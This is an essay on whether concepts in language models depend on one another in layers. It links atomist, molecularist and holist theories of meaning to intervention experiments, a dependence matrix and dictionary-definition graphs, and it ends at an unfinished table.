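# Whether concepts in language models depend on one another in layers, and how to test it

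## Holism, molecularism and atomism, and what a language model's concepts are

Philosophers of language have long disagreed about whether a word has its meaning on its own or only through its connections with other words. Someone who understands "apple" will normally know that an apple is a fruit, and someone who understands "fruit" will normally know that fruit is edible. So perhaps "apple" depends for its meaning on "fruit", and "fruit" on "edible", and the chain ends in a set of basic ideas that depend on nothing further. Or perhaps these are just facts that most people have learned, and a person could understand "apple" without knowing any of them. Or perhaps the chain never ends, and "apple" depends to some degree on every other word in English.

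A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict what comes next. It uses words such as "apple", "fruit" and "edible" competently, and researchers can look for the internal states that go with each word and interfere with them. They can therefore run experiments on the old question of whether concepts depend on one another. For example, they could remove "fruit" from the model and test whether it can still use "apple" and "edible". Nobody can do this to a person nearly as precisely. But the experiment needs a definition of "depends on", and philosophers have offered several.

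### Four views of how meanings depend on each other

Atomism, whose best-known defender is Jerry Fodor, is the view that each word or concept has its meaning independently of all others. Stainton and Viger (2000), reviewing Fodor's book *Concepts*, quote his definition that having one concept "never requires satisfying the metaphysically necessary conditions for having any other concept". This is a strong claim because it applies even to closely related concepts such as "dog" and "animal". Fodor, in *Unpacking a dog*, supports it with a thought experiment borrowed from Hilary Putnam. Suppose dogs turned out to be Martian robots. People could then fully grasp the concept of a dog and still correctly reject the inference from "it is a dog" to "it is an animal", so accepting that inference can't be a condition of having the concept. Fodor's "guess" is that no other non-trivial inference is a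 condition either. One case doesn't establish this, because an opponent can say that the condition is a weaker inference, such as from "it is a dog" to "it moves about by itself", which would still hold if dogs were robots.

Atomists hold that "dog" doesn't get its meaning from other words, and they usually appeal instead to causal links between the word and the things people apply it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes two difficulties with this. The first is that people sometimes misapply words. If someone calls a fox a dog at dusk, the atomist must explain why the meaning of "dog" doesn't include the fox, without appealing to the speaker's other beliefs. The entry finds no convincing account of how to do that. The second is that words like "of" and "unless" have no simple, isolated use like "that's a cat". Even atomists tend to make an exception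 for logical words, according to *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content* (2020). A model trained only on text poses a further difficulty, because it has never been able to apply "cat" to a cat. An atomist might answer that the text is causally linked to cats through the people who wrote it.

The main rival approach starts from a word's inferential role, which consists of what follows from sentences containing the word and what those sentences follow from. The clearest example is "and". From "p and q" one may infer p and may also infer q, and from p together with q one may infer "p and q". These steps seem to be all there is to the meaning of "and". Christopher Peacocke, whose book was the target of Fodor's argument about the robots, builds a theory of concepts on this pattern. As Ludwig (1994) describes the theory in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, a thinker has the concept of conjunction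 by finding exactly those steps "primitively compelling", which means, roughly, accepting them without deriving them from anything else. Everyday words are less clear-cut. PhilPapers' *Inferential theories of concepts* gives the example of "water", which a theory of this kind would identify through its links to "clear", "drinkable" and "liquid".

Anyone who takes this approach has to decide how many of a word's inferences are part of its meaning. People will infer from "that is an apple" that it is a fruit, that it grew on a tree, and that it would cost less than a pineapple. The last inference doesn't seem to be part of the meaning of "apple".

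Molecularism is the view that a word's meaning depends on a small set of other meanings, so only a few of the inferences involving a word count towards its meaning. The Stanford entry's example is "kill", which depends on "cause" and "die". Block (1998), in *Holism*, gives "chase", which a molecularist might explain as "try to catch". Michael Dummett developed the view most fully. According to Pinto (2001), in *The Justification of Deduction*, Dummett divides the sentences containing a word into two groups. The constitutive group for "fragile" is made up of simple sentences such as "this plate is fragile", and understanding the word consists in being able to understand these sentences. All other sentences containing the word, such as "I'm afraid I forgot that it was fragile", belong to the collateral group, because a listener must already know what "fragile" means to follow them. The constitutive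 group has to be small compared with the language.

Pinto finds it unclear how a learner who takes in the first sentences as unanalysed wholes could ever get the meaning of a single word from them. To explain this, he uses Neil Tennant's account of language learning, in which the learner guesses what whole sentences mean in context and how they are put together, and from this works out what their shared words mean. At some point the process reverses, and the learner uses those words to understand new sentences. The molecularist expects this to succeed, but the holist expects new sentences to keep forcing the learner to revise what the old words mean, however many sentences the learner has already heard.

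Michael Devitt is the other defender of molecularism usually named. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, describes him as looking for a sharp distinction between the assumptions that constitute a meaning and all the rest. This distinction is the weakest point of molecularism. Critics argue that nobody can draw it in a principled way and that molecularism therefore collapses into holism.

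Holism is the view that all meanings in a language are interdependent, so that changing one changes the rest. Willard Van Orman Quine is the usual starting point. He argued that experience never confirms or refutes a statement by itself, only a large body of statements together. Add the idea that the meaning of a sentence is the way one would confirm it, and meaning belongs to the whole body too. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block get to holism from inferential role. The Stanford entry shows how the dependence would spread: "squirrel" connects to "animal", "animal" to "koala", "koala" to "Australia", and chains like this one eventually reach every word. (Fodor and Ernest Lepore use "holistic" in another sense, for a property that nothing can have unless lots of things have it. Holists in the ordinary sense needn't accept that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism*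 point out that such a holist could allow a language with only one word in it.)

Holism has the odd consequence that nobody can accept a claim and later reject that same claim. Block's example is the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon". Someone who accepts the sentence and later rejects it draws different inferences from it. If all inferences count towards meaning, the sentence now means something different to them, so what they reject is not what they accepted. Harman and Block respond by replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. This makes holism more believable but harder to test, because a holist can then say that a change to "Australia" changes "squirrel" by an amount too small to detect. An experiment that found no change would not refute them.

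The way language models learn gives a reason to expect holism, but the fact that a model's concepts share machinery doesn't settle how far they depend on one another. Models learn from which words occur together, and the Stanford entry lists theories that equate meaning with such patterns among those that lead to holism. Training on a sentence about squirrels also adjusts parameters that help the model process sentences about Australia. But the same entry points out that the things that determine meanings may all depend on one another without the meanings doing so. Interdependence among the meanings follows only if every difference in what determines a meaning changes the meaning. In an election, for example, one changed vote changes what determines the winner but hardly ever changes who wins.

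Local holism is the view that some small clusters of concepts depend on each other mutually while the language as a whole does not. Kawczyński, writing in *Studia Semiotyczne*, says it applies the same principle of dependence as global holism, but only to part of the language. For example, Block observes that students don't learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" through definitions in terms they already understand, because there are none. They learn the words together, while learning to solve problems with them. Block offers this as a motive for global holism, but by itself it shows only that a handful of terms depend on each other, not that they also depend on unrelated words such as "mortgage".

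Peacocke's way of specifying concepts extends to such a circle. In Ludwig's statement of it, concept F is the unique concept C such that, to possess C, a thinker must meet conditions A(C). For a cluster of two, F and G are the unique C₁ and C₂ such that, to possess them, a thinker must meet conditions A(C₁, C₂). Neither concept comes before the other. A molecularist can accept this, since a small circle is still a small set of meanings, but it complicates any picture of concepts in layers, because some places in the order may hold a group of concepts that a thinker can only possess together.

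### Why "higher-level" is a bad name

People often call some concepts "higher-level" than others, but they can mean conflicting things by it. In a taxonomy, "animal" is above "dog" because it is the broader category. In a definition, the order may be reversed. If "dog" means something like "domesticated animal of a certain kind", then "dog" is built on "animal", which puts "animal" below it. Two people who agree that concepts come in levels may therefore disagree about which concepts are higher. Engineers use "higher" in a third sense when they speak of the higher layers of a neural network.

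If A's meaning depends on B's, A is the dependent concept and B is the base concept. A category is the broader concept and a member or subcategory of it is the narrower one, regardless of whether either depends on the other. "Apple" is narrower than "fruit" and, if the guess at the start was right, also depends on it. If the molecularist is right about "kill", it depends on "die", but killing is not a kind of dying, so neither concept is broader than the other. A level is a concept's place in an order of dependence, while a network layer is a processing stage of the model. We have no reason to assume that levels correspond to network layers, with base concepts in the early layers and dependent ones in the later layers.

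### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes the lists through a stack of network layers. Each network layer updates the list at every position and can draw on the lists at earlier positions, so the list for "apple" in "Adam's apple" comes to differ from the list for "apple" in "a green apple". The list for a token at a given network layer is called its activation at that layer. After the last network layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for each possible next token. The parameters, a much larger set of numbers, determine how each network layer updates the lists. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly to improve the predictions. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations change with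 each new text.

No part of the model is labelled "fruit", so researchers commonly look for a direction that corresponds to the concept. An activation h made of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list v of d numbers, scaled to length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the dot product h·v, which measures how far the activation extends along that direction. In two dimensions, for example, an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If h·v is high when the text concerns fruit and low when it doesn't, v is a candidate concept direction for "fruit". A researcher can look for one such direction at a time, or use a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to find many at once. Both approaches assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, but a concept could also be spread over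 several directions or take a form that no straight line captures.

Computing h·v reads the activation h without changing it. An intervention replaces h with another activation, such as h + αv, where the number α sets the strength and sign of the change, and lets the remaining layers process the result. If a positive α makes the model write about fruit and a negative α makes it avoid the subject, that is evidence that the model uses the direction v, and that h·v doesn't merely correlate with the topic.

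Activations hold a great deal of information that may play no part in what the model does next. From the activation for "apple", a researcher may be able to read "fruit", but perhaps also "red", "orchard", "computer" and "New York", and it would be rash to conclude that "apple" depends on all of them. Intervention tests dependence more directly, but a large enough change to the activation in any direction will spoil the model's output. If the model fails on "apple" after a researcher removes "fruit", the failure is evidence of dependence only if an equally large change to an unrelated concept does less harm.

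Whether any of this means the model has concepts depends on what it is to have a concept. Fodor argues in *Having Concepts* against the view that having a concept is being able to do something, such as tell dogs from other things or recognise certain inferences as valid. He proposes instead that having the concept "dog" is being able to think about dogs as such. Researchers who experiment on models draw on both views. They treat the direction as an inner representation, but nearly all their measurements are of abilities, namely which questions the model can still answer and which inferences it still draws.

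Suppose a model without its "fruit" direction can no longer tell that apples grow on trees. For someone who identifies concepts with abilities, the model's concept "apple" has been damaged. Fodor could accept the results and say that the model kept the concept but lost some of what it could do with it. This is a fair point, and no intervention can answer it. The experiments can establish an order of dependence among abilities. Concluding that meanings depend on one another in the same order requires a further premise, that meaning is at least partly a matter of such abilities. Molecularists and holists of the inferential kind already accept that premise, so the evidence can bear on their disagreement without either side first settling whether a model understands anything.

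### Four relations that pass for dependence

Even after someone has chosen a view of meaning and found the directions, "A depends on B" can mean at least four things, and each meaning needs its own test.

| Relation | In the case of "dog" and "animal" | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| B is part of A's definition | Without "animal" there is no understanding "dog" | Remove or change "animal"; see whether "dog" suffers more than unrelated concepts do |
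| The model computes A from B | While processing a text, the model uses its "animal" activation to produce its "dog" activation | Trace the route through the network layers, then block it |
| The model learns A after B | Competence with "animal" appears earlier in training | Compare saved copies of the model from different points in training; withhold "animal" and see whether "dog" still develops |
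| A is a kind of B | Every dog is an animal | Zoology settles the fact; the arrangement of the model's directions may show whether the model has registered it |

Whether one thing is a kind of another is a separate question from whether one concept depends on another. Whales are a kind of mammal, but people used the word "whale" for centuries while taking whales for fish, so "mammal" can hardly have been part of what they meant. "Bachelor" depends on "marry" if it depends on anything, but a bachelor is not a kind of marriage. So finding that a model's directions reproduce a zoologist's tree shows that the model represents facts about kinds, but not whether its concepts depend on one another.

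A model may also process a word without using its definition. Suppose "chase" means "try to catch". A model trained on a million uses of "chase" may process it as a single unit and never activate "catch". People may well do something similar. Stainton and Viger list, among Fodor's familiar complaints against definitions, that research on how people process words counts against treating a defined word as a complex expression in the head. A molecularist can accept this, since a definition may fix what a word means without anyone running through it each time. But it follows that failing to find "catch" active when a model processes "chase" is weak evidence against the definition.

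A model can compute concepts in the reverse of the order in which their definitions depend on one another. When a model is asked whether a sentence about a dog mentions an animal, it may well compute "animal" from the token "dog" a few network layers later, although the definition of "dog" depends on "animal". A researcher who took the order of computation for the order of meaning would wrongly conclude that "animal" depends on "dog".

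The order in which concepts are learned can't by itself show that one requires another. A model may master "mortgage" later than "dog" simply because its training text mentions dogs more often. Children often say "dog" well before "animal", which is the wrong order if "animal" is the base concept, unless their early "dog" isn't yet the adult concept. To show that one concept requires another, researchers have to keep the supposed base concept out of the training text and see whether the other develops anyway.

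## Stating a dependence claim that can be tested without assuming holism

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that no position between atomism and holism is defensible. If they are right, concepts are not arranged in layers, because a concept that depends on any other concept depends on all of them.

Yen (2017), in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, lays out Fodor and Lepore's argument. It starts from the assumption that an expression's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to other expressions. Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to separate the relations that fix the meaning from those that don't. Here they follow Quine, who attacked the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic sentences, which are true because of how the world is ("some bachelors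 are tall"). They conclude that if any relations fix the meaning, all of them do. This is holism, which they find unacceptable, so they reject the assumption. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, they use the argument against the whole inferential role (or "conceptual role") approach to meaning.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a distinction can exist without an agreed criterion for it. Geographers have no agreed point at which a hill becomes a mountain, but Everest is clearly a mountain. Yen accepts this, but thinks the molecularist must also give a reason to believe that only some relations matter. Molecularists usually give an example. Someone stops inferring "frustrated" from "bachelor", and "bachelor" seems to mean what it did before, so that inference can't have been part of the meaning. Yen replies that what determines a meaning can change without changing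 the meaning, just as votes can change without changing who wins an election. This can happen when one change offsets another, so the molecularist would also have to show that none of the word's other relations shifted at the same time. Yen thinks this is very hard to show about a language. It is more feasible in a language model, because a researcher can repeat the change in many different ways, and the side effects are unlikely to cancel out every time.

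Michael Devitt accepts the demand for a principled line and says that every theory of meaning faces it. He draws the line by reference, so an inference helps to fix a word's meaning only if it helps to fix what the word refers to. His support comes from how people explain each other's behaviour. When a woman fills a glass from the tap and drinks it, we say that she was thirsty and believes that water quenches thirst. The same explanation works for people who share few of her other beliefs about water, so Devitt concludes that the meaning we attribute to her word "water" can't include every inference she draws with it. Yen agrees that Devitt has found a principled line but sees no reason here to prefer his view to holism, since people's inferences could differ and still together determine the same meaning. But a holist who adopts this defence no longer claims that changing one meaning changes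 the rest, which is the claim that an experiment could test. Devitt's criterion is hard to apply to a model trained only on text, because people disagree about whether its words refer to anything.

Michael Dummett holds that a sentence's meaning depends only on the part of the language needed to justify it directly. The direct way to establish that a basket holds more apples than oranges is to pair them off and see whether an apple is left over. Someone could also work it out from the total paid for each fruit and the factors of those two sums, but nobody needs that arithmetic to understand the claim. Dummett expects these dependences to give language "a hierarchical structure deviating only slightly from being a partial order". A partial order has no loops, but it can leave some items unranked relative to each other, as "red" and "fruit" might be.

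Dummett worries more about the lack of such an order than about the number of dependences. Pataut (2008) makes this clear in *Holisme, anatomicité et hiérarchie* by separating three cases, in which a sentence depends on infinitely many others, on a finite number too large to inspect, or on a handful. Even with a handful, if no order holds among them, nobody can tell which part of the language is responsible for the meaning. Molecularists respond that a sentence may depend only on sentences of equal or lower logical complexity. But Pataut points out that accepting this for logical words such as "and" doesn't settle whether names of natural kinds follow any similar order. Most of the concepts a researcher would test in a language model are also non-logical.

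Cozzo, in *Does epistemological holism lead to meaning-holism?*, offers a criterion that is easier to use, based on how speakers react when someone refuses an inference. A detective finds a bloodstain in room 7 and infers that Tom was there. If a colleague objects, the detective can explain DNA testing. Now suppose Tom says he remembers being in room 7. Ethel accepts this and doubts neither his honesty nor his memory, but still refuses to conclude that he was in room 7. There is nothing left to explain to her, and people would decide that she doesn't understand the sentence. For Cozzo, an inference helps fix meaning only if speakers treat refusing it as a failure to understand. He denies that this brings back analytic truth, because speakers can treat an inference as beyond justification and still be wrong. For example, European zoologists found problems with their own vocabulary when the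 first platypuses arrived from Australia.

These inferences create one-way dependences between words, which Cozzo calls presupposition. "Room" presupposes "wall", because someone who thinks that walls are a drink doesn't understand "room" either. "Wall" presupposes "people", because people make walls, but "people" doesn't presuppose "wall", because a girl who grew up in the desert and never heard of buildings could still understand "people". "Strawberry" doesn't presuppose "hairdryer", since we trust that someone understands "strawberry" without checking whether they understand "hairdryer". Cozzo counts a language as holistic only if every two of its words presuppose each other. His evidence consists of judgements about what speakers would say. The judgement about "strawberry" is hard to dispute, but the claim that "wall" presupposes "people" is doubtful, since caves have walls that nobody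 made.

*Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content* leaves it to psychology to determine which features belong to a concept. Psychologists explain how people sort things into categories by supposing that people represent each category with a limited bundle of features. The bundle that best predicts behaviour is a reasonable guide to what the concept contains. Atomists object that such bundles don't combine properly. For example, people think of a pet fish as living in a bowl, though this isn't part of their idea of a pet or of a fish. The paper replies that concepts must be able to combine without such additions, but needn't always do so.

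This last approach suggests how a researcher can proceed without settling the dispute. Even if nobody can justify a dividing line in advance, as Fodor and Lepore argue, a researcher can disturb one concept, measure how much this impairs each of the others, and check whether the results show such a line. A few large effects and many negligible ones would be evidence that the model's concepts have limited dependences. If the effects declined smoothly from large to small, any cut-off would be arbitrary, which would support Fodor and Lepore's argument.

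### How far dependence travels along a chain

The argument for holism also relies on chains, such as the one from "squirrel" through "animal" and "koala" to "Australia". Such chains connect almost any two words, but they don't show that one depends on the other. "Squirrel" may depend on "animal", and "koala" on both "animal" and "Australia", without "animal" depending on "koala". In that case, following only dependencies from "squirrel" leads to "animal" but not to "Australia".

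Even if every link ran in the right direction, a change at one end of the chain could fade before reaching the other. If each link passes on half of the change it receives, three links pass on an eighth and ten links less than a thousandth. Total interdependence follows only if dependence passes along the chain undiminished, or nearly so. Dependence that comes in degrees can fade, but Cozzo's presupposition does not, because understanding one word is a strict requirement for understanding the next.

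Even when a change fades along each chain, its remote effects may not be negligible, because many chains may connect the same two words. Five hundred chains that each carry a thousandth of a change could together carry half of it, if their effects all pushed the same way. The total effect therefore has to be measured, since neither the existence of chains nor the weakness of any single chain shows how large it is.

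### Nearest neighbours and the case for holism about language models

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, argue that language models embody a holistic conception of meaning. They start from the idea that words with similar meanings tend to appear near similar words. In their toy example, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing". The counts are 48, 4 and 2 for "cat", and 0, 10 and 47 for "bird". Each word's counts form a vector, and the standard way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", and about 0.06 for "bird" and "cat". Grindrod and colleagues call the model holistic in the sense that "cat" is close to "dog" because of its relations to other words.

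Grindrod and colleagues then face the objection that holism makes meaning unstable, as in Block's example of the sentence about Bernini. They answer that a word's absolute position in the space doesn't matter, since rotating the whole space would change every coordinate but leave all the distances the same. They take a word's meaning to consist in its relations to other words, and they identify it from the list of the word's nearest neighbours.

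To see how stable these lists are, they built a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, by counting which words occur within ten places of each other. Then they added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words and rebuilt the model. "Know", which Stein uses 1,405 times and Hemingway three times, kept the same nearest neighbours in the same order, starting with "understand", "it" and "see". Its similarity to "understand" rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284. The neighbours of "glass" changed completely, from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". Stein uses "glass" only twice, while Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café.

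Grindrod and colleagues got a similar result in a larger test. They trained Word2vec, a small neural network that learns to predict a missing word from the words around it, on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, and then on the same articles plus the whole *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which added another 21 million. The neighbours of "atomism" changed noticeably, while those of "can" stayed almost the same, apart from "tend" and "allows" swapping places at the end of the list. They advise caution about this comparison because Word2vec starts from random numbers, so even two runs on the same text give somewhat different results.

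These results fit a claim weaker than holism, if holism means that changing one word's meaning changes all the others. By the nearest-neighbour criterion, the meaning of "glass" changed but the meaning of "know" didn't. The weaker claim is that relations among words fix what each word means. Grindrod and colleagues assume this direction of dependence, setting aside the rival view that words appear together because of what they already mean. They also leave open how similar two speakers' meanings must be for communication to succeed. They suggest that success may come in degrees, or that one would have to find the threshold by observing when people complain of being misunderstood.

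Similarity also can't give the direction of dependence, because it is the same in both directions, whereas "wall" might depend on "people" without "people" depending on "wall". Neighbour lists can be lopsided, but this reflects how crowded each region of the space is. For example, "dialectic" may be among the ten nearest neighbours of "atomism" even though ten other words are nearer to "dialectic" than "atomism" is. To test for dependence, a researcher has to disturb one word and check whether the model can still use the other.

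### What counts as a change in meaning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that what determines a meaning may change without changing the meaning, and that anyone who assumes otherwise will probably need a substantial account of how use determines meaning. Researchers who experiment on a model also can't assume that a change in one is a change in the other. If they remove "Australia" from the activations, the later activations for "squirrel" will probably change slightly, simply because the model processes both through the same arithmetic. An altered activation shows only that something that determines the meaning has changed.

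So a test needs a stated criterion for a change in meaning. A workable criterion includes a set of questions about each concept, a way of scoring the answers, and a threshold for how far the score must fall to count as a change. The researcher should fix all of this before the experiment. Otherwise they could interpret almost any result as a change in meaning or as no change.

Choosing the questions raises the dispute about the line again, though in a more manageable form. A researcher must first exclude questions that mention the removed concept or have it as their answer, because failing them is trivial. For example, a model that has lost "fruit" will get "Is an apple a fruit?" wrong. To choose among the rest, the researcher could borrow Cozzo's criterion and keep a question only if people would take a wrong answer as a sign of not understanding the word. "Can you eat an apple?" would probably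 pass, but "Do apples cost less than pineapples?" wouldn't. A holist will object that excluding questions about prices assumes what molecularists need to prove. The simplest solution is to score both kinds of question and report the scores separately.

### The dependence matrix

Suppose a researcher disturbs concept B and tests the model on concept A. Let R be the score on A's questions after this intervention, C the score after a matched control of equal strength, and g the score that guessing would earn. The dependence of A on B is then

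D(B, A) = (C − R) / (C − g).

For yes-or-no questions, g is 50%. If the model scores 90% after the control and 60% after losing B, then D(B, A) = (90 − 60) / (90 − 50) = 0.75. A value of 0 means losing B lowered the score no more than the control did, and 1 means it reduced the model to guessing. If the control alone brings the score close to guessing, the denominator is close to zero, and the researcher should repeat the experiment with a weaker intervention.

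The choice of control can bias the result. The control is often to remove an unrelated concept, but according to the holist no concepts are unrelated. If every concept depended equally on every other, removing "mortgage" would harm "apple" as much as removing "fruit" does, and subtracting one effect from the other would give zero. Removing a random direction avoids this problem, but the model may make little use of that direction, in which case removing almost any real concept will look harmful by comparison. It makes sense to use both controls and see whether the conclusion changes.

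The dependence matrix lists these values for every pair, with a row for each concept disturbed and a column for each concept tested. Each diagonal entry gives the effect of disturbing a concept on that concept itself, and should be close to 1. If it isn't, the intervention failed to remove the concept, and the rest of that row is not evidence for or against dependence. The four views predict different patterns in the off-diagonal entries.

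| View | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Atomism | Values near zero everywhere off the diagonal |
| Concepts in layers | Triangular after reordering: with base concepts listed first, all sizeable values lie on or above the diagonal |
| Local holism | Small blocks of sizeable values along the diagonal, one for each cluster, and a triangular pattern between the blocks |
| Holism | Sizeable values throughout |

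The numbers in the example below are invented. Each row is for the concept disturbed, and each column is for the concept tested. Values of 0.10 or more count as sizeable.

| | colour | red | fruit | apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **colour** | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| **red** | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| **fruit** | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| **apple** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Removing "colour" badly damages "red", but removing "red" hardly affects "colour". "Apple" depends strongly on "fruit" and weakly on "red", perhaps because some of its questions concern what apples look like. Nothing depends on "apple". All the sizeable values lie on or above the diagonal, so these four concepts form layers, with "colour" and "fruit" at the bottom, "red" above "colour", and "apple" at the top. The value for "colour" and "apple" is 0.15, which is 0.60 × 0.25, as one would expect if the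 damage reached "apple" only through "red" and faded at each step.

The triangle appears only when the concepts are in a suitable order. In alphabetical order, the same values would lie on both sides of the diagonal. Of the 24 ways to order four concepts, three give a triangle, because "apple" must come last, "red" must follow "colour", and "fruit" can go anywhere before "apple". A researcher who looks for a good order after seeing the results may find one in noise, especially with few concepts. A triangle is more convincing if the researcher proposed the order beforehand.

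To test molecularism, one has to count the sizeable values in each column as well as check that the matrix is triangular. A triangular matrix rules out loops, but molecularism also requires each concept to depend on a comparatively small set of others. With 100 concepts, every entry above the diagonal could be sizeable, and the last concept would then depend on the other 99.

If removing "red" reduced "colour" by 0.45 instead of 0.05, the two concepts would depend on each other. This might happen if the model's grasp of "colour" consisted partly in its grasp of particular colours. No order would then give a triangle, because a sizeable value would lie below the diagonal whichever of the two came first. If the researcher treated them as a single cluster, the triangle would return, with the cluster and "fruit" first and "apple" depending on both.

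### Why an order among clusters proves nothing

A mutually dependent cluster contains every concept that can reach the others, and be reached from them, by a chain of dependence. If two clusters depended on each other, chains would connect all their concepts in both directions, so they would be one cluster. Clusters therefore always form an order without loops, which is why the matrix becomes triangular again when its concepts are grouped and ordered by cluster. This holds for any matrix, even a completely filled one, where the order consists of a single cluster. So finding an order among clusters is not in itself evidence of layers.

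The informative measure is the share of concepts in the largest cluster, which is one in four in the original example and two in four after the change. For 100 concepts, strict layers would give 1% and holism 100%. A few small loops are compatible with molecularism, since even dictionaries define some words in circles. A largest cluster of 5% would fit local holism, while one of 80% would mean that most concepts can't be ordered in layers. Atomism would also give 1%, but unlike strict layers, it would produce almost no large values off the diagonal.

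This share depends heavily on the cut-off. In the changed example, a cut-off of 0.50 leaves no cluster larger than a single concept, 0.10 gives a cluster of two, and 0.02 puts all four concepts together. A single false value can also turn a long chain of 50 concepts into one cluster by linking its two ends. A matrix of 100 concepts has 9,900 entries off the diagonal, so an error rate of 1% would produce about 99 false values. The researcher should therefore report the share at several cut-offs and repeat the measurement with new questions.

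Even a correct cluster can suggest more dependence than there is, because its definition ignores how dependence weakens along a chain. Suppose ten concepts form a ring, and each affects the next by 0.20 and the one after that by 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.10, all ten belong to one cluster, though each depends on just one other by more than the cut-off. A large cluster is what a holist would expect only if its block of the matrix is full rather than nearly empty.

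With these precautions, a researcher can state a claim that could turn out false. One such claim is that, among these 100 concepts, scored on these questions, the largest cluster contains fewer than ten concepts at every cut-off from 0.10 to 0.30, and at least nine in ten of the sizeable dependences between clusters follow the order proposed beforehand. The researcher doesn't have to assume that all meanings depend on one another, or that they don't. Even if the claim is true of these 100 concepts, it may not be true of the rest of the language.

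### Very weak dependence

A holist can always reply that the small values aren't really zero. Suppose the model answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions about squirrels after losing "Australia" and another 10,000 after the control, and scores 90% both times. With ordinary sampling error, this rules out a difference of more than about 0.8 percentage points, which corresponds to a D of about 0.02. Lowering that limit to 0.002 would take a hundred times as many questions, and no finite number would lower it to zero.

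There are also too many pairs to test. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. If a researcher picks 300 of them at random and finds no sizeable dependence, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all pairs have one, but that could still mean almost 25 million pairs.

Such results limit how strong universal dependence can be and how common strong dependence can be, but they don't refute the claim that everything depends on everything to some tiny degree. Grindrod and colleagues quote the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared this to gravity. Very small and distant particles exert some pull, but physicists have to ignore it and concentrate on the larger regularities. A holist may still believe that losing "Australia" affects "squirrel" by less than 0.02, even if we find layers among all the dependences large enough to measure.

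## Drawing up a candidate order of concepts

To propose an order of concepts before an experiment, a researcher needs a list of pairs, such as "fruit" and "apple", and a prediction of which concept in each pair depends on the other. They could take these predictions from dictionary definitions, a taxonomy, or one of the sets of basic meanings that linguists have proposed. They could also invent concepts whose order they know, or ask the model to define words.

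### How a dictionary becomes a graph

We can use a dictionary to predict what nearly every word depends on, because a reader has to understand the words in a definition first. Those words have definitions too, so a reader who knew no words could never get started. Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, asked how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest by looking them up. They treated the dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it helps to define. If the definition of "apple" is "red fruit", arrows run from "red" and "fruit" to "apple". Each arrow leads from a candidate base concept to a candidate dependent concept.

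Picard, Blondin Massé and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented 14-word dictionary in *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009). They remove every word that doesn't help to define any other, then repeat this with the remaining words until they can't remove any more.

| Round | Words removed, with their definitions |
|---|---|
| 1 | apple (red fruit), banana (yellow fruit), tomato (red fruit) |
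| 2 | fruit (edible), red (dark colour), yellow (light colour) |
| 3 | colour (light dark), edible (good) |
| Never | good (not bad), bad (not good), light (not dark), dark (not light), no (not), not (no) |

"Apple", "banana" and "tomato" are removed first because no definition contains them. After that, no remaining definition contains "fruit", "red" or "yellow", so they are removed next, followed by "colour" and "edible". The process stops there because each of the six remaining words appears in the definition of another. These words form the Kernel, and anyone who knows them can learn the rest from their definitions.

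The Kernel is level 0, and every other word is one level above the highest-level word in its definition. "Red" is at level 2 because its definition contains "colour", which is at level 1. "Apple" is at level 3. In this dictionary the levels are the rounds of removal in reverse, but that isn't always so. If we added "night" with the definition "dark", we would remove it in the first round, since no definition contains it, but it would be at level 1.

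The Kernel contains three pairs of words that help to define each other: "good" and "bad", "light" and "dark", and "no" and "not". "Not" also helps to define the words in the other two pairs, but none of those words helps to define "no" or "not". The pair "no" and "not" therefore depends on nothing outside itself, which makes it the Core of this dictionary. The other two pairs are Satellites.

A reader needs to know only one word from each pair in the Kernel in advance. Someone who knows "not" but neither "good" nor "bad" can't learn either of them, because each definition contains the other word. But a reader who knows "good", "light" and "not" can learn "bad", "dark" and "no" immediately, then "colour" and "edible", and so on up to "apple". Each of the three pairs offers two choices, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimum grounding sets, which are the smallest sets of words that make the rest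 of the dictionary learnable.

The same reasoning applies to any dictionary. A grounding set must include at least one word from every loop of definitions, since a reader who knows none of the words in a loop can't learn any of them from their definitions. Any set that meets this condition is enough. If a reader who started with such a set got stuck, every remaining unknown word would have another unknown word in its definition, and following these back would eventually lead round a loop of unknown words. This can't happen, because the reader already knows a word in every loop.

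None of the eight sets is better than the others, so the graph gives no reason to call "good" more basic than "bad". A researcher who relies on the graph should predict that the two concepts depend on each other.

### Full-size dictionaries

*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to four English dictionaries, including WordNet, a database that gives definitions and records relations between words. The table shows the counts for each dictionary. The percentages for the Kernel and the minimum grounding set are shares of all the words, while those for the Core are shares of the Kernel.

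| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Core | Minimum grounding set |
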